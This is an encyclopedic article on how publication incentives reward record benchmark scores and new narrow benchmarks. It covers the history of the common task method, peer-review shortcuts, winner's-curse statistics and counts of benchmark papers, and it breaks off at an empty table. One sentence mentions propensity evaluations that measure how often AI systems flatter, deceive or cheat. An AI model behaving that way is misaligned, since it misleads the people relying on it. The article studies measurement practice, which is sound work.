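# Publication incentives and the spread of narrow AI benchmarks

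## What benchmarks are and how they came to organise AI research

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers share to compare AI systems. Researchers who report a record score on a well-known benchmark, or publish a new one that others adopt, can advance their careers through the papers, citations and attention they gain. Critics argue that these rewards favour tests of single small skills and produce many results that add little to the understanding of AI as a whole. Defenders reply that competition on shared tests has driven much of the progress in AI.

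Suppose a researcher wants to know how well AI systems convert units. She writes four questions and gives one point for each answer within 1 percent of the correct value. This scoring rule is called the metric. She then tests three systems on the questions.

| Question | Correct answer | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 miles in kilometres | 4.83 | 4.83 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10 kilograms in pounds | 22.05 | 22.05 | 22 | 22 |
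| 68 °F in °C | 20 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| 5 US gallons in litres | 18.93 | 20 | 18.9 | 20 |
| **Score** | | **50%** | **75%** | **25%** |

A public ranking of the three systems (B, then A, then C) is called a leaderboard. System B's 75 percent is the state of the art, or SOTA, meaning the best score reported so far on this benchmark. A fourth system that also got the temperature right would set a new SOTA. The order depends on the metric as well as on the systems. If the researcher had required answers correct to two decimal places, A would have kept its two points and taken the lead, because B and C would have scored zero.

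Under the definition in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021), a dataset and metric form a benchmark only if a research community has adopted them as its shared way of comparing methods. A set of questions that only one person uses is therefore not yet a benchmark. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes adoption as an often informal process. One team picks a dataset because it is easy to get. If the team's system does well and others cite it, the next team has to report a score on the same data to show an improvement, and so do later teams.

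### Narrow and broad tests

A narrow benchmark tests one skill or one small field. Many narrow tests are also low-level, meaning that the skill is only a component of anything a person would want done. MNIST, a 1998 dataset of small images of handwritten digits, is a clear example, since the only task is to identify the digit in each image. Yann LeCun, one of its creators, kept an informal leaderboard on his website. The textbook chapter *Datasets*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, reproduces the February 1999 version, which has 28 entries with error rates from 12 percent down to 0.7 percent. Another narrow test, a side task in the 2012 ImageNet image recognition competition, required programs to sort photographs of dogs into 120 breeds (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014).

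Narrowness alone does not make a test bad. A post office that wants a machine to read postcodes needs to know how often the machine misreads a digit, and a broader test would be less informative.

At the other end are tests built like school or professional exams. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) covers 57 subjects across the sciences, the humanities and other fields. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, describes it as 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions and says technology executives now recite their company's score to shareholders. According to *Benchmarking Culture* (2026), by the machine-learning researcher Ben Recht, OpenAI presented GPT-2 with fairly standard datasets and metrics, but by GPT-4 it was advertising results on standardised tests written for people.

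### Construct validity and contamination

Two faults can undermine a benchmark of any breadth. The first concerns construct validity, which is how well a test measures what its users say it measures. The researcher above could call her four questions a unit-conversion test and be roughly right, but if she calls them a test of scientific reasoning, System B's 75 percent shows much less than the name implies.

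Raji and colleagues accept that two of the field's best-known benchmarks, ImageNet for vision and GLUE for language, are useful. But they object to treating a score on them as evidence of general ability, because the contents reflect what was convenient to collect. One of ImageNet's creators described the project as an attempt to map the entire world of objects. Yet among the 1,000 categories in the ImageNet competition's main task, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan count 118 breeds of dog and only three kinds of person: groom, baseball player and scuba diver.

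Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. If System B's developers had trained it on a web page that listed the four conversions, its score might reflect memory and not show how well it handles a fifth. Language models learn from enormous collections of web text, so contamination is hard to rule out. Orr and Kang cite a finding that one dataset commonly used to train language models contained test examples from GLUE. Hardt compares the problem to cramming for an exam, because a worse model can beat a better one if it is better prepared. His remedy is to give every model the same task-specific training just before the test, so that all are equally prepared.

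Contamination can put systems in the wrong order. Poor construct validity can leave the order correct and still mislead people about what it means.

### The common task method

Researchers adopted shared tests partly because they could not check one another's claims. Around 1960, several American laboratories had programs for reading handwritten characters, and each had evaluated only its own. Highleyman and Kamentsky, two researchers at Bell Labs, asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, then put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards. Orr and Kang recount that one rival method, whose inventors had reported 78.4 percent accuracy, scored 19.6 percent on the shared characters. Highleyman offered to mail the data to anyone who paid for copying and shipping, though he warned that it was an incomplete and temporary standard.

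Speech recognition had no comparable check, and it suffered as a result. In 1969 John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Labs, published a letter accusing the field of attracting money through glamour and deceit. He wrote that its researchers behaved "like mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers", building elaborate systems that did little or failed obscurely, and that nobody learned anything definite from them. Liberman writes in *Fred Jelinek* (2010), an obituary of the speech-recognition pioneer, that Pierce's letter and an earlier report on machine translation from a committee Pierce chaired halted most American research in the two fields.

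Distrust was common in neighbouring fields too. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, recall that reviewers in computational linguistics gave high grades to papers from their own school of thought and low grades to papers from others. Researchers seeking grants would declare the last round's problems solved and promise something more ambitious. When Church began writing about part-of-speech tagging, the labelling of words as nouns, verbs and so on, colleagues told him the problem was already solved. These memories come from one participant, and nobody has checked them by counting the reviews, but they are consistent with Pierce's complaint.

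In 1986 Charles Wayne started a speech-recognition programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. He borrowed a practice from Jelinek's group at IBM, which compared algorithms on stable training and test data, using a metric that a computer could calculate. Wayne used the same practice to compare whole research teams. Every team worked on the same task with the same data, and the US standards institute, NIST, prepared test sets and ran the evaluations. Researchers now call this arrangement the common task method, or common task framework. One early product was TIMIT, a collection of recordings in which 630 people each read ten sentences.

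The method was not popular at first. Some researchers complained that frequent testing made them feel they were back in kindergarten, and Liberman's summary for a session at the 2011 AAAS meeting describes the method's origin as "an attempt to ensure against fraud". Attitudes changed once people had the data on their own machines. In a passage quoted by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, Church writes that people who had objected to being tested twice a year began testing themselves every hour.

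Liberman lists several reasons for the method's success. New groups could enter cheaply because the task and data were already prepared. Teams working on the same problem formed a community. DARPA could also show its funders a steadily falling error rate, which justified further funding in years when there was no product to show. In his account, small improvements accumulated over decades, without any major breakthrough, until speech recognition and machine translation became usable.

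The method let people compare claims without trusting the person making them. A funder who knew no phonetics could understand an error rate, and a reviewer from a rival school found it harder to dismiss a better number. Using a well-known dataset also countered the suspicion that a researcher had chosen data to flatter an algorithm. Church and Hestness say that computational linguistics papers without an evaluation section had become unusual by the early 2000s.

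### ImageNet and GLUE

The ImageNet competition, which ran every year from 2010 to 2017, brought the method to a much wider audience. Teams trained their programs on more than a million labelled photographs. The organisers kept the labels of the test photographs secret, scored each team's predictions on a server and held a workshop afterwards. In the main task, a program could make five guesses about each photograph, and the organisers counted an error only if all five were wrong.

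In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet competition. ImageNet (2012) reported an error of 15.3 percent for the network, or 16.4 percent without extra training data, and 26.2 percent for the best rival team. Researchers had argued for decades about whether neural networks were worth pursuing, and this gap of about ten points came from a test that neither team controlled. Recht credits the competition with the field's turn to neural networks. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 2.25 percent in 2017. The organisers then retired the task.

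GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) applied the format to written language. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled nine English tasks from existing datasets, withheld some of the test answers and ranked systems on a website by their average score. The tasks are narrow, such as judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, or whether a sentence is grammatical. The designers argued that because some tasks came with little training data, a system could do well across all nine only by carrying over what it had learned from one to another. This is a reasonable argument for testing transfer between tasks, but it does not by itself show that an average of nine sentence-level exercises measures general understanding of language.

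Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe an experiment that tested how far benchmark results hold on new data. Recht and three colleagues built a new ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Every model did worse on it, by a margin equal to about five years of progress, but the models stayed in much the same order. Hardt concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks and that the scores themselves do not carry over to other data. The stability of rankings is the best defence of benchmarking, though Hardt notes that on benchmarks that combine many tasks, adding a few weak models to the list can change the order of the leaders.

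### Record scores and competition

Campolo (2025), who studies AI research from the outside, asks in *State-of-the-Art* how benchmarks affect a field's sense of progress. The phrase "state of the art" appears in the title of a 1787 book on "the present state of the art of navigation", and he argues that in machine learning SOTA still refers to the present. It marks the current best system without setting a goal for the field. Progress becomes a series of record scores, and when systems approach the maximum, researchers build a harder test and continue. Campolo also thinks benchmarks limit conflict, because people who disagree about how intelligence works can still agree on which system scored higher. He offers both ideas as hypotheses. They would explain why a record score could become the field's unit of achievement before anyone complained of SOTA-chasing, Church's later name for publishing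 records of little lasting value.

Orr and Kang argue that benchmarking turned machine learning into a competitive sport, with the dataset as a standard court on which any two teams can meet. Their main example is the Netflix Prize. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could improve the accuracy of its film recommendations by 10 percent, and a public leaderboard tracked the entries. In the final hours contestants kept refreshing the leaderboard. The winning entry of 2009 combined 104 algorithms, but Netflix never used it because the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering work.

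Orr and Kang take this as a sign that rank had displaced usefulness as the goal. The episode shows that a high rank does not guarantee usefulness, but three historical cases cannot show how often the two diverge, or what most researchers want when they enter a competition. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that the same contest also established the value of matrix factorisation, a technique that researchers had proposed for film recommendations in 1998 without showing that it beat the usual methods.

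All the tests described so far measure capability, which is what a system can do when asked. Propensity evaluations measure what a system tends to do when it could act in several ways, such as how often or how strongly it flatters, deceives or cheats.

The history of shared tests leaves open how the rewards for record scores and new benchmarks work, how those rewards affect the measurement of AI, and whether propensity evaluation, a much younger practice, is developing in the same way.

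## How peer review rewards a record score

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences. Rogers and Augenstein (2020), in *What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?*, point out that almost every hiring and grant committee takes a conference's low acceptance rate as a sign of a paper's quality. (NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of AI that deals with human language.) How much a record score helps its author's career therefore depends largely on how reviewers respond to it.

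### From a bold number to an accepted paper

Suppose a researcher has a new method for answering questions about charts. She tests it on a benchmark of 1,000 questions and reports its score beside those of two earlier methods, with the best score in bold, as is customary.

| Method | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | 796 | 79.6% |
| Previous record | 809 | 80.9% |
| New method | 813 | **81.3%** |

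She submits the paper to a conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scientific society for NLP. Three reviewers and a meta-reviewer assess each submission, and authors can reply to the criticism. Reiter (2026), in *What is the purpose of ACL conferences*, says the process takes about three months and expects it to collapse without reform because submissions are growing so fast. The load was already heavy in 2023, when ACL had 4,490 reviewers for 4,864 submissions and a default quota of six papers per reviewer, according to Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues (2023), in *Program Chairs’ Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023*. At least 26 percent of the reviewers were students.

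Reviewers with a few hours per paper cannot rerun the experiments. They also have to compare very different papers, such as a thorough study of a minor problem and a sketchy study of an important one. Rogers and Augenstein argue that reviewers therefore replace the hard question of how good a paper is with an easier one, such as whether it beats the state of the art. They can answer that very easily because results tables show the best score in bold. Other shortcuts on Rogers and Augenstein's list include how polished the English is, how fashionable the topic is and how famous the laboratory is.

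The Gradient's *How Can We Improve Peer Review in NLP?* argues that record results are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a valid contribution. A method can be valuable without scoring higher, since it may need less computing power or data, or be easier to interpret. Expecting a record also gives researchers a moving target, because someone else may set a higher score before they submit.

If the committee accepts the chart paper, its record score will also bring citations. The next team to work on the benchmark needs the 81.3 percent for its own comparison table, so it would cite her paper even if nobody had learned anything from her method. This is an inference from how comparison tables work. Other researchers then copy the format. Gordon (2021) writes that many authors present their work as a record score to improve its chances of acceptance, even when it would make a better paper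 as a scientific study.

### What the critics blamed

The main criticism of this system dates from 2018 to 2022. Kenneth Church and Valia Kordoni use the term SOTA-chasing only for record papers that "contribute little of lasting value". Measuring the problem therefore requires judging what each paper contributed, because a simple count of record papers would include those from which the field learned something.

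Church and Kordoni name two root causes. The first is a lack of leadership. In their account, senior figures such as Charles Wayne at DARPA once set long-term goals, and evaluation served those goals. Now students look for a project that will succeed at the next conference, and they can find many on websites that list benchmarks and current records. The second cause is how conferences assign papers. Software sends many submissions to reviewers who do not know the area, so authors need an argument, such as a record score, that will persuade an unqualified or uninterested reader.

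This diagnosis differs in emphasis from Anna Rogers's. She has written at length about lazy reviewing and tried to teach reviewers better habits. Church and Kordoni agree that the reviewing is bad but doubt that tutorials and rules will help. They blame the badly designed process rather than the authors and reviewers, who respond sensibly to it.

Lipton and Steinhardt observed in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) that researchers often change several things at once and then credit the most impressive change for the gain in score. The usual check is an ablation study, in which the researcher removes one component at a time and measures how much the score drops, but many papers lacked one. In the most striking example, Melis and colleagues re-examined published improvements in language modelling that earlier authors had credited to new network designs. They found that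 the gains came from better hyperparameter tuning, meaning more careful adjustment of the settings that govern training. With equal tuning, a plain LSTM, a type of network hardly modified since 1997, topped the leaderboard.

In this case, the original papers could mislead readers even if all their numbers were correct. A reader would have built more elaborate networks when the useful lesson was about tuning.

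Lipton and Steinhardt also suggest why reviewers let such papers through. Conference review has only one round, so rejecting a paper does not ensure that anyone will fix its flaws, and a reviewer may feel obliged to accept a paper with strong results and a weak explanation. Press coverage and investors add further rewards. They label all this speculation, and they take several of their examples of flawed work from their own papers.

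### What conference records show

Most of the evidence above consists of what experienced participants say they have seen. Since then, researchers have begun to count.

At ACL 2023 the organisers let authors flag faulty reviews, and authors flagged 12.9 percent of all reviews. They flagged 5.38 percent for relying on shortcuts, a category that combined "not SOTA" (state of the art) with "not novel", "not surprising" and "too simple", so at most 5.38 percent were flagged for objecting to the lack of a record score. That figure may overstate or understate how often reviewers did so, because disappointed authors have a motive to complain and a reviewer can hold the lack of a record against a paper without writing it down.

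The same organisers compared acceptance rates by the type of contribution authors declared. About 61.5 percent of submissions were "NLP engineering experiments", which include most attempts to improve on the state of the art. The committee accepted 46.66 percent of these and 47.33 percent of the others. It accepted 56.85 percent of theory papers and 66.25 percent of reproductions of earlier work, though reproductions made up only about 2 percent of submissions.

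This counts against the idea that reviewers simply prefer record-seeking papers to other kinds. It does not show whether an engineering paper needs a record to be accepted, which would require comparing engineering papers that set a record with equally good ones that did not. ACL 2023 was also unusual because Rogers and colleagues matched reviewers to papers partly by type of contribution and asked them to read a tutorial that warned against "reject if not SOTA".

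*LazyReview* (Purkayastha, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the text of 684 reviews from 2022. GPT-4 picked out passages where the reviewer may have taken a shortcut, and researchers with reviewing experience classified 500 of them. Unjustified demands for extra experiments were the most common shortcut, followed by complaints about novelty and about language errors. Complaints about the lack of a record score were not among the top three. Two annotators using the original reviewing guidelines often disagreed. Their agreement score was 0.31, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and better guidelines raised it only to 0.52.

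These reviews were also written after the official warnings. The EMNLP conference published a list of bad reviewing shortcuts in 2020, and ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing platform that ACL conferences now share, added such a list to its guidelines in 2021. Reviewers may have dropped the habit or only stopped admitting to it. The critics' claim about reviewers' motives remains plausible, but the available counts do not show that those motives were the main reason for rejection.

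### How luck produces records

The chart paper beat the previous record by four questions in 1,000. To see how little this means, treat the benchmark as a random sample of all the chart questions that someone might have written. A method that would answer 80 percent of all such questions correctly will score a little more or less than 80 percent on this sample. The typical size of the deviation, called the standard error, is

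√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 0.0126, or 1.26 percentage points.

The new method's lead of 0.4 points is less than a third of that.

Suppose that 20 teams each develop a method with a true accuracy of 80 percent, and that the random errors in their scores are independent. The highest of the 20 scores will be, on average, 1.87 standard errors above the true value. With a standard error of 1.26 percentage points, that is about 2.4 points, so the winning team will report about 82.4 percent on average for a method no better than the others.

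If the teams publish one after another, several of them will set records. The first does so automatically. The second has a one in two chance of beating the first, the third has a one in three chance of being the best so far, and so on. Leaving ties aside, the expected number of records is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20 ≈ 3.6.

After the first paper, two or three more would report an advance in the state of the art even though the methods had not improved.

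Real teams share some of their luck, because they all use the same questions. If the sample happens to contain many hard ones, every score falls and no team gains an advantage. This makes the winning score less exaggerated. With a correlation of 0.5 between the methods' scores, for instance, the exaggeration drops from 2.4 points to about 1.7. The expected number of records stays near 3.6 because each method is still equally likely to score highest, although closer scores make ties more common.

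Statisticians and economists call the general problem the winner's curse. When someone picks an option because it looked best in the data, the same data tends to overstate how good it is. *Inference on Winners* develops corrected estimates for such cases, such as choosing the best policy in a randomised trial or the best investment strategy in past data. D. Sculley and colleagues applied the phrase to machine learning in 2018, as part of a broader complaint that rigour had not kept up with the speed of new results. They described cases in which this had slowed progress.

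Chance affects a score through the network's random starting point as well as the choice of questions, so training the same network twice will usually produce two different scores. In *The obsession with SOTA needs to stop*, Beckham criticizes papers that give no estimate of this uncertainty, and asks what it means for a method to score 95.09 percent when the previous record was 95.01. Even with 10,000 test items, the standard error at that level is about 0.22 points, nearly three times the gap. Beckham adds that researchers often tune their own method thoroughly and rival methods barely, which biases the comparison however large the test is. He accepts high scores as an engineering goal, since people who ride in self-driving cars need the best system available.

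### Why many narrow tests make records cheap

A field with one large benchmark has one record to break. If it has ten narrow ones, a researcher has ten chances. Take ten equally good methods and ten independent tests. Any one method has a 1 in 10 chance of coming top on a given test and a 9 in 10 chance of missing. The probability that it comes top on at least one of the ten is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

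A method no better than its nine rivals has about a 65 percent chance of ranking first on at least one of 10 tests, so six or seven of the ten methods should be able to truthfully report a first place. With 20 tests, each method's chance rises to 88 percent.

Pooling the tests would remove most of the effect. If each of the ten tests has 1,000 questions, the combined test has 10,000, with a standard error of 0.4 points and a single winner. A reader who sees all ten scores for all ten methods can also tell that none stands out. The problem arises when authors choose which results to print, as companies also do when they announce a model. New benchmark papers keep giving authors more results to choose from, and reviewers who ask for extra experiments may do the same.

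The 65 percent figure assumes that results on different tests are independent. Tests of closely related skills tend to have the same winner, which lowers the figure, and a method that really is better will win more often than it would by chance. The calculation shows how much evidence a first place on one narrow test provides by itself, but it doesn't estimate how many published records are due to luck.

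The choice of tests matters even when the methods do differ. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) use "lottery" to mean all the ways a method can look superior for reasons other than its own quality. The most important is a match between the method and the tasks that the field happens to have adopted. To demonstrate this, they took the scores of about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a successor to GLUE with eight language tasks, and recalculated the ranking for each selection of four tasks. The 70 possible selections produced six different winners. For the top three or top five places, almost 60 of the 70 rankings disagreed.

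Only six of the 55 models ever came first, which is also a sign of some stability. Changing the tasks changed which of a few strong models came first, but papers print the first-place score in bold.

Dehghani and colleagues point out that the usual remedy, averaging over tasks, is itself biased towards all-rounders. A model that is excellent at one task and poor at another will rank low even if a user needs only the first. They also say that in image recognition and NLP, the community largely settles which benchmarks count. In recommender systems and reinforcement learning (training by reward), authors have more say over their tasks and set-ups, and they can fit the test to the method. Dehghani and colleagues call this "rigging the lottery", though they say it can happen inadvertently.

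### A model of authors and reviewers

Reviewers' habits affect what authors write, and the large number of submissions affects how carefully reviewers read. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) models this feedback mathematically. The work was prompted by AI systems that write whole papers and AI tools that review them, but the model also covers human authors and reviewers.

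Each author in the model chooses between acceptance-oriented research, planned around what reviewers reward, and exploratory research, whose reception is less certain. Each reviewer chooses between careful assessment and proxy assessment, which relies on cheap signs of merit. A bold number would be one such sign, although benchmarks do not appear in the model. Liu and colleagues assume these chances of acceptance:

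| | Careful review | Proxy review |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory paper | 65% | 45% |
| Acceptance-oriented paper | 45% | 65% |

An acceptance is worth 1 unit to the author. Producing an exploratory paper reduces the author's return by 0.2 units, and producing an acceptance-oriented one reduces it by 0.1. If every reviewer is careful, exploration yields more, at 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45 against 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35. If every reviewer uses proxies, exploration yields 0.25 and the acceptance-oriented approach yields 0.55. The two yield the same when a quarter of reviews rely on proxies. Acceptance-oriented papers also add to reviewers' workload, and once more than half of authors produce them, reviewers do better by using proxies. Among both authors and reviewers, the strategy with the higher return spreads.

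From almost any starting mixture, the system settles into one of two states: either all authors explore and all reviewers are careful, or all authors aim for acceptance and all reviewers use proxies. Both states have a 65 percent acceptance rate, so counting publications would not distinguish them. But Liu and colleagues set the scientific value of an accepted exploratory paper at 1 and that of an acceptance-oriented one at 0.6, so the average value per submission is 0.65 in the first state and 0.39 in the second. The second state persists because an author who switches to exploration alone gives up more than half of the expected reward.

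With these numbers, a conference could break the cycle permanently by giving more than 75 percent of submissions a careful outside assessment, or by paying reviewers enough for careful work. Temporary payments could also work if they lasted until enough people had changed their habits. Reforms too small to restore careful reviewing at a conference that has lost it might still preserve it where it is already common.

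These results rest on illustrative numbers, not estimates from conference data. Liu and colleagues describe their model as a warning about a mechanism rather than a forecast. The loss of value is also an assumption. If an acceptance-oriented paper has a value of 1.2, people behave exactly as before, but the supposedly bad state becomes the better one, with a value of 0.78 per submission. By dividing research sharply into two kinds, the model also leaves out work like AlexNet, which broke a record and changed the field. Testing the model would require measuring whether overloaded reviewers rely more on signs that are quick to check, and whether authors then change what they study.

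### The case for competition

In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt accepts nearly all of the critics' objections to benchmarks, including that they can narrow research and encourage gaming, and that scores give a distorted picture of ability. But he argues that benchmarks worked anyway, and that this needs explaining.

Machine-learning researchers publish their test data online, although statistics textbooks tell them to lock it away and use it sparingly. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes such as frogs, trucks and ships, and there must be far more unpublished attempts. The order of well-known models on CIFAR-10 still largely matches their order on ImageNet, which matches their order on many other datasets. This is surprising, because with so many people competing over so little data, one would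 expect the leaders to be the luckiest models or the best adapted to the quirks of the test. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order.

If rankings carry over like this, a reviewer who favours the higher score is using a shortcut that works fairly well. It is also a better shortcut than reputation or prose style, because it allows an unknown student with imperfect English to beat a famous laboratory.

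Hardt's second argument is that competition produced results, such as the turn to neural networks in the ImageNet years. He argues that anyone who accepts that AI has made real progress must also accept that benchmarks have in some sense worked. Dehghani and colleagues, despite their doubts, also credit shared benchmarks with major breakthroughs. Insisting on a full explanation can also delay important results. Lipton and Steinhardt acknowledge that the AlexNet paper combined several techniques without ablation studies, and that some later proved unnecessary. But because the result was so important and the experiments so expensive, waiting for a more thorough paper might not have been worth it.

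Luck cannot explain progress this large. Even on a test of only 1,000 photographs, AlexNet's ten-point lead would be more than five times the standard error of the difference, and the real test was much larger.

This defence shows that chasing records is not pointless in general, but it gives much less support to records set by small margins. Hardt's evidence concerns prominent models, many of them separated by clear differences, and it cannot show that a lead of four questions in 1,000 will hold on a new test. Reviewers who treat 81.3 percent as an achievement and 80.8 percent as a failure are still rewarding random variation.

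Lipton and Steinhardt's complaint is also valid, because a reliable ranking shows which system is better but not why. The plain LSTM did well on the same leaderboard as more elaborate networks once someone had tuned it properly. Until then, people had drawn the wrong conclusion about network design from the published ranking.

The defence is weakest for current language models, as Hardt himself says. Developers rank these models on collections of many tasks, and he compares combining the tasks into one ranking to holding an election, where every voting rule has faults. The more diverse the tasks, the more the ranking depends on irrelevant changes. This fits the SuperGLUE experiment, where the choice of tasks changed the winner.

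No one can know how the field would have developed without leaderboards. Hardt calls the success of benchmarks an observation made in hindsight. Dehghani and colleagues ask how far a different class of models that happened to suit the popular tests less well would have advanced with the same money, talent and computing power.

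## Why a new benchmark makes a publishable paper

A researcher who does not want to compete for a record can write a new test instead. Suppose she notices that no benchmark covers charts with logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies the value instead of adding to it. She collects 500 such charts, writes two questions about each and tests 20 models on them. The best model answers 38 percent correctly, and a group of students answers 90 percent. She reports that current models cannot read logarithmic charts, names the benchmark and puts the data online. She had no earlier record to beat, and any team that later reports a better score will cite her.

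Real papers often follow this pattern. In *Major Theme at ICLR 2026*, the newsletter airesponsibly (2026) summarises several from ICLR, one of the three major machine-learning conferences. EDIT-Bench consists of 545 edits to existing code, collected from real use of coding assistants, and only 3 of the 40 models tested scored above 60 percent. VitaBench tests agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) in simulated food delivery, shopping and travel. Even advanced models completed only 30 percent of the tasks that combined several of these settings. Both benchmarks cover work that people want done and that earlier tests had neglected, so a paper can follow this pattern without being trivial.

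A low score is the good result in such a paper, and authors have some control over it. If the chart researcher drafts 5,000 questions, a leading model answers 80 percent correctly, and she keeps only the 1,000 it got wrong, the same model will score close to zero on the finished benchmark. Other models with similar weaknesses will also do worse than on the full set. The failures are real, but readers can't tell from the score how common they are unless she explains how she chose the questions.

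### What a benchmark costs and earns

Testing 20 models on 1,000 questions produces 20,000 answers. Companies charge for their models by the token, which is a word fragment. If each answer uses 2,000 tokens, the experiment uses 40 million, which costs $200 at an assumed price of $5 per million.

Training even a modest language model costs far more. Take one with 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and a trillion tokens of training text. A common rule of thumb multiplies parameters by tokens by six to estimate the arithmetic operations required:

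6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²²

An Nvidia A100 chip running at 40 percent of its top speed would need about 130,000 hours for this, which would cost about $200,000 at an assumed $1.50 an hour. A researcher can adapt an existing model for much less, but she may have nothing to publish unless she can show that her version is better than its rivals.

Some benchmarks are expensive too. Sokolov and Kogan (*NeurIPS 2026*) report that a coding agent used 156 million tokens on a set of 300 software tasks. At that rate, 20 agents would use about 3.1 billion tokens, costing roughly $15,600 at the same assumed price. Expert labour can cost more than computing. For CounselBench, a test of answers to mental-health questions, 100 mental-health professionals produced 2,000 evaluations.

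Researchers receive full academic credit for benchmark papers at NeurIPS, the largest of the three major machine-learning conferences. The conference opened a Datasets and Benchmarks track in 2021 because such papers often did not present a new algorithm, as its papers usually did. Accepted papers appear in the same proceedings as main-track papers.

Benchmark papers do not obviously have an easier route into NeurIPS. The Datasets and Benchmarks track accepted 25.3 percent of submissions in 2024, compared with 25.8 percent in the main track, according to NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025). But the chairs noticed that reviewers tended to give dataset papers higher scores that were closely bunched. They suggest that a dataset is less likely than a new method to be "technically incorrect", and that its merit is largely a matter of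 judgement. Senior reviewers therefore ranked the papers against one another before the final decisions.

Reviewers also do not always examine the dataset. In an anonymous NeurIPS survey, 11 percent of the 155 reviewers who responded said they had judged submissions from the paper alone.

### Why a narrow skill is easier to claim as new

A researcher who introduces a test of reasoning has to explain how it improves on dozens of others and defend the claim that it measures reasoning. Both are easier with a benchmark for reading logarithmic charts, and a reviewer can quickly search for an earlier test of the same skill.

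Researchers can also find an almost unlimited number of new narrow skills to test. In chart reading, for example, combining ten kinds of chart, ten subjects and twenty languages gives 2,000 possible benchmarks. Each could truthfully be called the first of its kind, though a model would probably score similarly on most of them.

NeurIPS's rules allow for this kind of originality. The 2025 chairs write that a dataset filling a gap in a small research area may be as valuable or novel as one on a well-established problem. The 2026 reviewing guidelines list a new data domain or wider task coverage among the ways a dataset can be original, provided that it supports new claims about AI systems. They also direct reviewers to consider whether a benchmark fills "a meaningful gap". The chairs have good reason to be this open, because researchers working on a rare disease or a language with few speakers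 would otherwise struggle to publish tests that their fields need. But researchers can more easily show that a gap exists than that anyone needs it filled.

### Counting the new tests

The most detailed count of benchmark papers comes from *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026), which covers large language models (LLMs) and systems built on them. Wang, an independent researcher, searched arXiv, where AI researchers post papers, often before peer review. He found 14,767 papers from January 2022 to August 2026 that introduced or substantially updated a reusable test. The count excludes papers that only used an existing benchmark or released training data.

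| January to August | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with a new or updated test | 1,683 | 3,284 | 5,734 |
| Share testing agents | 9.0% | 13.0% | 28.3% |
| Share using model-generated material | 49.5% | 53.1% | 51.3% |
| Share using an LLM judge | 25.8% | 35.5% | 40.3% |

The number of papers nearly doubled in the first year and rose by another 75 percent in the second. In the first eight months of 2026, researchers posted almost 24 a day.

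Wang automated the search because there were too many candidates to read. A simple classifier ranked 1,153,355 papers by title, abstract and subject category, and kept about the top 15 percent from each month. A language model, GLM-5.3-Flash, then processed the abstracts of these 173,032 papers and kept 16,428. It also processed the full text of nearly all of those, made the final selection, and recorded what each test covered and how it worked.

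Wang checked a random sample of 100 selected papers and judged that 99 belonged in the count, so false inclusions are probably rare. He also found no eligible papers among 200 of the 980,323 that the classifier had discarded, but that sample is too small to rule out many omissions. If it was a simple random sample, finding none is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5 percent, or some 14,700 missed papers, which is as many as he found. The real number is probably much lower, because authors usually announce a new benchmark in the title or abstract. Still, if the classifier was worse at recognising the vocabulary of earlier years, the count overstates growth.

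The total may also count the same benchmark more than once, since several papers may describe versions of it. It does not directly measure narrowness either. The share of papers that tested general or cross-domain ability rose from 27.5 percent in early 2022 to 47.1 percent in early 2024, then fell to 39.0 percent in 2026, so there was no steady shift towards specialised subjects. However, a test labelled as general can cover one small skill, such as remembering an earlier instruction, so the labels do not show whether tests have become narrower.

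In a separate analysis, *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify more than 100,000 peer-reviewed papers from 22 conferences. Dataset and benchmark papers rose from 10.07 percent of the sample in 2022 to 18.16 percent in 2025. However, the 2025 data are incomplete, and the mix of conferences differs from year to year. If the missing conferences publish proportionally fewer benchmark papers than the others, the full-year share will be lower.

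The number of benchmark papers depends heavily on the definition used. The airesponsibly newsletter reports that benchmarking was the largest category at ICLR 2026 on one website's list, with 71 papers. That is only 1.3 percent of the 5,355 papers that Sokolov and Kogan give for the conference, so the category must leave out many papers that introduce a test.

The NeurIPS track has a less regular record. The main-track figures below for 2023 and 2024 come from Paper Copilot's *nips statistics*, and those for 2025 come from NeurIPS.

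| Year | Submissions to the benchmark track | Submissions to the main track | Benchmark track per 100 in main track |
|---|---|---|---|
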